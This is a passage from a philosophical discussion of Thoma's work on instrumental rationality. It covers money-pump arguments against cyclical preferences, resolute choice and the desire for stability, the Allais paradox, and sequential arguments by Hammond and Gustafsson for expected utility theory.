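Gustafsson notes that this reasoning assumes the tenant would trust herself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. He gives a pump that does not need this assumption. In the apartment version, the tenant has A, and the agency first asks her for $25 to stop making offers. If she refuses, it will offer her C, and if she refuses that too, it will offer her B. If offered B, she would take it rather than keep A. She would therefore accept C when offered it, since refusing would lead to B and she prefers C to B. Refusing to pay thus leads to C, and since she prefers A− to C, she pays immediately.

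A resolute tenant can escape all of these pumps. In Rabinowicz's case, she can plan to accept B and C and then refuse to pay for A. When the last offer comes, she can choose counter-preferentially, keeping C although she prefers A−. Or she can adjust her preferences for the occasion so that she prefers C, as McClennen suggests resolute agents do. She also needs a reason not to plan for A− in the first place. Schwartz's rule does not give her one, but Q and the Uncovered Choice Rule do.

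Neither way looks instrumentally rational if the standard is the tenant's preferences at the moment of choice, because the first goes against those preferences and the second replaces them. The verdict changes if the standard is her desires for space, a good view, a short commute and money. Given non-uniqueness, the ranking C, B, A, A−, from best to worst, may express these desires as well as her cycle does. Keeping C instead of paying for A fits this ranking, so it is permissible by the standard of her desires, whether she adopts the ranking for the occasion or merely acts as if she had.

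Thoma argues that defenders of the money-pump argument have to accept non-uniqueness, meaning that more than one ranking can express the tenant's desires correctly. They want to give her a reason to replace her cycle with an acyclic ranking, so at least one acyclic ranking must express her desires correctly. But if only acyclic rankings did, her cycle would already be a mistake, so we could not assume, as the pump requires, that she should act on it. If the cycle and an acyclic ranking are both acceptable, however, the tenant can keep her cycle and depart from it only when she would otherwise lose money.

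Thoma also finds non-uniqueness plausible in itself, at least if any acyclic ranking expresses the tenant's desires. Specialists in decision-making have many methods for combining several criteria into one ranking, such as weighted sums and weighted products, and they disagree about which is best. It would be surprising if the tenant's desires determined which method to use.

### The desire for stability

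The money-pump argument might do better on the economists' view of preferences as dispositions to choose. On that view, the tenant cannot avoid paying by acting against her preference, because keeping C would show that she prefers it. But she can still avoid paying by changing her preference at the right time.

Acyclic preferences don't protect her either unless they are stable. Suppose she ranks the options C, B, A, A− during the first two offers, so she accepts B and then C. Before the third offer, her ranking changes to A, A−, C, B, which expresses her desires equally well. She now pays $25 for A, even though her preferences were acyclic at every point.

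Someone whose preferences are stable can avoid every money pump only if those preferences are acyclic. Thoma concludes that the money-pump argument supports acyclic preferences only for people who desire stable dispositions to choose. Such a person has a reason to settle on one ranking and keep it. Someone without this desire can have cyclical preferences and adjust them when necessary to avoid a pump.

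Stability has a practical advantage for everyone, since a tenant who relies on timely adjustments has to watch for money pumps and may forget what she could have had earlier. But this advantage disappears if she knows what offers are coming and what she will forget, as the argument assumes. Stability also has a drawback, because if the self-torturer always prefers setting 300 to 301, he must refuse to move from 300 to 301 even when that is the only step on offer and he is in no danger of going too far.

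Thoma finds the desire for stability neither strange nor uncommon, because being settled in how one trades off competing desires has some appeal. But instrumental rationality cannot require anyone to have this desire. Even someone who has it does not have to maximize when choosing among three or more options unless she also wants her choice not to depend on which other options are available.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

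Gustafsson starts from the principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free, rather than arguing that acyclic preferences are useful. He describes the loss as a loss in a dimension the agent cares about, so he too appeals to attitudes towards features of outcomes. But he thinks an agent should act on her preferences between whole outcomes, and he rejects both ways of being resolute.

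His objection to counter-preferential choice is that a full description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so her preferences between outcomes should capture all of it. If she prefers A− to C, all things considered, keeping C is irrational. This relies on an assumption that Thoma rejects. A description of A− can include the garden, the short commute and the missing $25, and the tenant can still weigh them badly, or in only one of several acceptable ways.

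Gustafsson argues against adjusting one's preferences, writing that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He thinks that if the tenant has to change her preferences to avoid paying, the original ones were irrational. But she has to change them only if she must act on whatever preferences she has, and Thoma denies that she must. The change also need not remove the cycle, because the tenant can come to prefer C to A− while still preferring A to C when A is free. Gustafsson would answer that if she prefers A to C, she must be willing to pay something for A, so the agency can lower its price. She could then adjust her preferences again.

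Gustafsson has another objection to such adjustments, which does not depend on the standard. If the tenant can change her preferences at the start, she has an extra option, and we can imagine a case in which the drawbacks of taking it outweigh the benefits. This is a problem for a tenant who has to adjust her preferences to refuse, but not for one who can refuse counter-preferentially.

Gustafsson and Thoma would still disagree even if he accepted desires as the standard. He holds that if a rational person's series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational too. Otherwise, nothing would guide her away from completing the series at any moment. Q conflicts with this because it can imply that the tenant is irrational for paying $25 even if her desires supported each swap when she made it. Abraham raised the same worry. Thoma can answer it for people who desire stability,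 since departing from a ranking they have settled on frustrates a desire at that moment. For everyone else, she has to maintain that a series can be irrational even though every choice in it is permissible.

Gustafsson might also object to the desire for stability. He thinks it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake, and he acknowledges that this view restricts what people may prefer and so goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. If the restriction also covers caring about stable dispositions, it rules out the desire that Thoma's version of the money-pump argument needs, but a Humean cannot accept such a restriction.

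## Dynamic consistency under uncertainty

The television viewer and the tenant know what each of their choices will lead to. People who are uncertain choose between prospects, and expected utility theory is the standard theory of how they should choose. Thoma argues that instrumental rationality does not require anyone to follow this theory, for much the same reasons that it does not require acyclic preferences.

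The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In one of Thoma's examples, a commuter thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Cycling has a utility of 4 in dry weather and 1 in rain, and the subway has a utility of 2 either way. Cycling has an expected utility of 2.5 and the subway 2, so she should cycle. The utilities have to represent more than the order of her preferences, because if cycling in dry weather had a utility of 2.5, the order would be the same but she should take the subway.

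### The Allais lotteries

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to the theory in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets at random, and four lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

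Many people prefer B to A, because B guarantees them a million. They also prefer C to D, because C offers a much larger prize for only a slightly smaller chance of winning. But if u(x) is the utility of winning x million dollars, preferring B to A means that

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and so 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0).

The second inequality means that D has a higher expected utility than C. No utilities can therefore fit both preferences.

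The preferences violate separability, the requirement that preferences between prospects not depend on what happens in states where the prospects agree. For example, if you prefer a game with a 10% chance of winning a pitcher of beer to one with a 20% chance of winning a pint, separability says this preference should not depend on how likely you are to get to play. In Allais's case, A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* points out that without this requirement, people can still rank their options but need not maximize expected utility.

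Some defenders of the theory answer that winning nothing feels worse in A than in C, because you gave up a certain million. If so, the table lists two different outcomes as "$0". Thoma replies that we can imagine someone who cares only about money and still has these preferences, and it is not obvious that he is irrational.

### Rory's choice

Thoma calls this person Rory and asks what he will do if he learns part of the result before he chooses. At t1, he finds out whether the winning ticket is one of 1–89. If it is, he gets $1 million in the version based on A and B, and nothing in the version based on C and D. If it is not, he chooses at t2 between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. (The dissertation gives this chance as 1/11, but ten of the eleven remaining tickets win.)

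The choice at t2 is the same in both versions. If Rory prefers the sure million and takes it, he ends up with lottery B in the first version, as he wanted, but with D in the second, although he preferred C at the start. If he prefers the gamble instead, he ends up with C in the second version, but with A in the first, although he initially preferred B. Someone with Allais's preferences who makes the same choice at t2 in both versions therefore goes against an initial preference in one of them.

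In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used this kind of problem to defend expected utility theory. As McClennen reconstructs it, Hammond's argument makes two demands:

- **Sophistication:** the agent makes sophisticated choices, based on her preferences between prospects.
- **Advance choice:** she ends up with the prospect she would have picked if she had settled everything in a single choice at the start.

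Hammond treats advance choice as part of "consequentialism", because he thinks the order of choices and chance events should not matter if the same consequences are attainable. Given some technical assumptions, anyone who satisfies both advance choice and sophistication must maximize expected utility. Rory is sophisticated but violates advance choice. If he took the gamble at t2, he would satisfy advance choice but violate sophistication.

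Thoma objects that the two demands depend on different standards. Suppose we judge Rory at t2 by his preferences over the prospects still open to him, a standard Thoma calls "open prospects". He prefers the sure million to the gamble, so he should take the million, as sophistication requires. The prospect he wanted to face at t1 no longer matters, so this standard gives him no reason to satisfy advance choice.

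We could instead judge Rory by his preferences over the prospects open at the start, which Thoma calls "initial prospects". He still prefers C to D, so he should take the gamble. This supports advance choice but conflicts with sophistication. It also means that the 89% risk of getting nothing still matters at t2, when he knows he has escaped it. The economist Mark Machina has defended a similar view, on which people with such preferences regard a risk they have already run as still relevant.

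If Rory's preferences were separable, the two standards would agree and he could meet both. But neither standard gives him a reason to meet both. Thoma argues that even if both sets of preferences counted, Rory would only have a reason to compromise between them, not to change them.

Rory's situation resembles temptation because he would choose differently at t2 than he would have at t1. But unlike the viewer, whose ranking of outcomes changes, Rory keeps the same preferences. He prefers C to D throughout, and a sure million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Thoma argues that if only open prospects count, his preference for C is irrelevant at t2, when he can no longer choose between C and D as wholes. This holds even though the preference lasts and may seem to give him a reason to take the gamble.

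### Do prospects matter in their own right?

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental rationality without separability*, presents a dilemma. Either people's attitudes to prospects matter in their own right, or prospects matter only because of the outcomes they may lead to. She argues that the sequential argument doesn't show in either case that people should have separable preferences.

If attitudes to prospects matter in their own right, it is hard to criticize any preference between prospects. Even state-wise dominance is in doubt. This principle requires you to prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in at least one. In the dissertation, Thoma imagines a subway passenger who is offered a free coffee if it rains later. The passenger would like the coffee, but she cares more about knowing in advance what will happen, so she refuses. Her refusal violates dominance,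 but if certainty is one of her ends, she has made no instrumental mistake.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a more familiar case from the economist Peter Diamond. You can give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie, and you think the two outcomes are equally good. By dominance, tossing a coin is then no better than giving the good to Robbie. Many people would still rather toss a coin, because this gives both a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is reasonable because chances can be valuable in themselves. Their example makes it more plausible that attitudes to prospects matter in their own right, but it does not help anyone who wants to derive expected utility theory from instrumental rationality.

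A decision theorist can try to defend dominance by including certainty or fairness in the description of outcomes. For the passenger, having no coffee when this was certain in advance would then be a different outcome from having no coffee after an uncertain offer. Thoma allows this but points out that if every outcome includes the whole prospect it came from, there are so many different outcomes that the theory places few constraints on choice.

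Prospects may instead matter only because of their outcomes. This restores dominance, but Thoma thinks it also permits a wide range of attitudes to risk. Suppose you desire only muffins and can keep 40 or toss a coin for 100. Either choice seems rational, although it might be irrational to give up 99 muffins for the same toss. Likewise, given his desire for money, Rory can rationally choose C or D, and take the sure million or the gamble. He therefore doesn't have to follow the preferences he happens to have over prospects, so neither of Hammond's demands is a requirement of instrumental rationality.

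An expected utility theorist could object that if you desire every muffin equally, a 50% chance of 100 muffins serves your desire better than 40 muffins for certain. Thoma replies that how strongly you desire each outcome does not determine how much risk you should take to get it. She places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does, and the sequential argument was supposed to meet that burden.

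### Paying to be bound

Thoma thinks dominance supports a better argument against Rory. Suppose that before the draw, he can pay a fee to bind himself to C. He predicts that he will otherwise take the sure million and end up with D. If the fee is small enough, he prefers C minus the fee to D, so he pays. But he could have got C without the fee by refusing to pay and taking the gamble at t2. Whichever ticket wins, he is worse off by the amount of the fee than if he had done that. For similar reasons, he would pay not to learn at t1 whether the winning ticket is one of 1–89.

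Thoma used her principle Q to explain what was wrong with the tenant's $25 payment. Her principle S extends Q to uncertainty. Under S, an agent loses something if another series of choices would have given her the same outcome in every state, except with more of something she desires in at least one state. As with Q, the loss counts against her only if her desires would have supported the choices needed to avoid it. Rory's desire for money permits the gamble at t2, so he violates S. The tempted viewer might not violate S, because her desires at t2 may really favour a second episode.

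The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objects that Rory cannot get C for free. Thoma answers, as in the television case, that only Rory's sophisticated way of choosing rules this out.

But Rory does not need separable preferences to avoid the loss. Like the resolute tenant, he can plan to take the gamble and then take it, which gives him C without the fee. He can also refuse to pay and take the sure million, which leaves him with D. This does not violate dominance, because D pays $1 million on ticket 100, where C pays nothing. As with cyclical preferences, Thoma concludes that only people who desire stable dispositions to choose have a general reason to adopt the standard preferences.

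Thoma also sees a limit to this defence. If Rory treats his whole life as one long decision, adjusting his preferences to fit it may amount to having separable ones. She discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson. The colleague refused a coin toss that would either win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of a loss. According to Thoma, resolute people who consider everything relevant to their choices will behave approximately like expected utility maximizers, even if they are averse to risk in single choices. They can avoid this by considering their decisions more narrowly or being less strictly resolute, and instrumental rationality seems to permit both. But their choices then depend so much on how they frame each decision that a formal theory of their attitudes to risk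 can predict little.

### Gustafsson's single principle

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) argues for the opposite conclusion without relying on Hammond's two demands. His main principle is that you should not follow a plan if you prefer the prospect of another plan available at that point. He applies it at every stage, including before the first choice.

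Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the ticket is drawn. If it lands heads, Rory can have A for free or B for a small fee. If it lands tails, he can have D for free or C for a small fee. Because he prefers B to A and C to D, he pays either way. Before the toss, his overall chances are as follows:

| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | $0 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 5% | 50% | 45% | yes |
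| Never pay | 5% | 50% | 45% | no |

He gets nothing for the fee. Before the toss, he prefers the plan of never paying, but after it, he prefers to pay. He therefore cannot satisfy Gustafsson's principle both before and after the toss. Gustafsson concludes that Allais's preferences are irrational, because rational preferences cannot force a person to violate a requirement of rationality.

In his book on money pumps, Gustafsson adds an offer before the toss. Suppose Rory can pay $1 to avoid the later offers, each of which would cost him $2. He predicts that he would accept either one, so he pays the $1. He then gets A on heads and D on tails, which he could have had for free by refusing every offer.

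Gustafsson always judges a plan by the prospects available when the agent considers it, so Thoma cannot accuse him of mixing open and initial prospects. But she can object that his principle still requires people to follow their preferences over prospects. If prospects matter only because of their outcomes, Rory may refuse to pay after the toss without losing anything. Gustafsson thinks such counter-preferential choice is irrational, both here and in the tenant's case.

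Gustafsson's argument is harder to answer if attitudes to prospects matter in their own right. A desire for certainty could explain why the passenger refuses the coffee, but it cannot explain why Rory pays, because a fee he pays in every case makes nothing more certain. Thoma could reply that each payment after the toss serves the ends Rory has then, and that in the version without the $1 offer he has no choice to make before the toss. Gustafsson would answer that he is criticizing the set of preferences, not a single payment. They would then disagree about whether a set of preferences can be instrumentally irrational because it leads to such losses, even if every preference in it expresses one of the person's ends.

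### When the uncertainty ends

Bradley and Stefánsson defend Allais's preferences without resolute choice. They reject the assumption that a person should rank plans in a sequential problem the way she ranks the corresponding lotteries in a single choice. Someone who wants to eliminate risk or future regret may prefer C to D if she must choose before the draw. But if she will choose after learning that tickets 1–89 have lost, she knows she will be able to secure a million, so she should plan from the start to take it. If Rory had these motives, he would end up with D as planned. He would also rather choose after learning this than before, so he would have no reason to pay to bind himself to C.

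This explanation works best for people who care about risk or regret. Rory cares only about money, and D pays the same on every ticket whether he chooses it before the draw or reaches it by taking the sure million at t2. If Thoma is right about the muffins, Rory's desire for money permits him to prefer C when choosing before the draw and D when choosing at t2, but it gives him no reason to do so.
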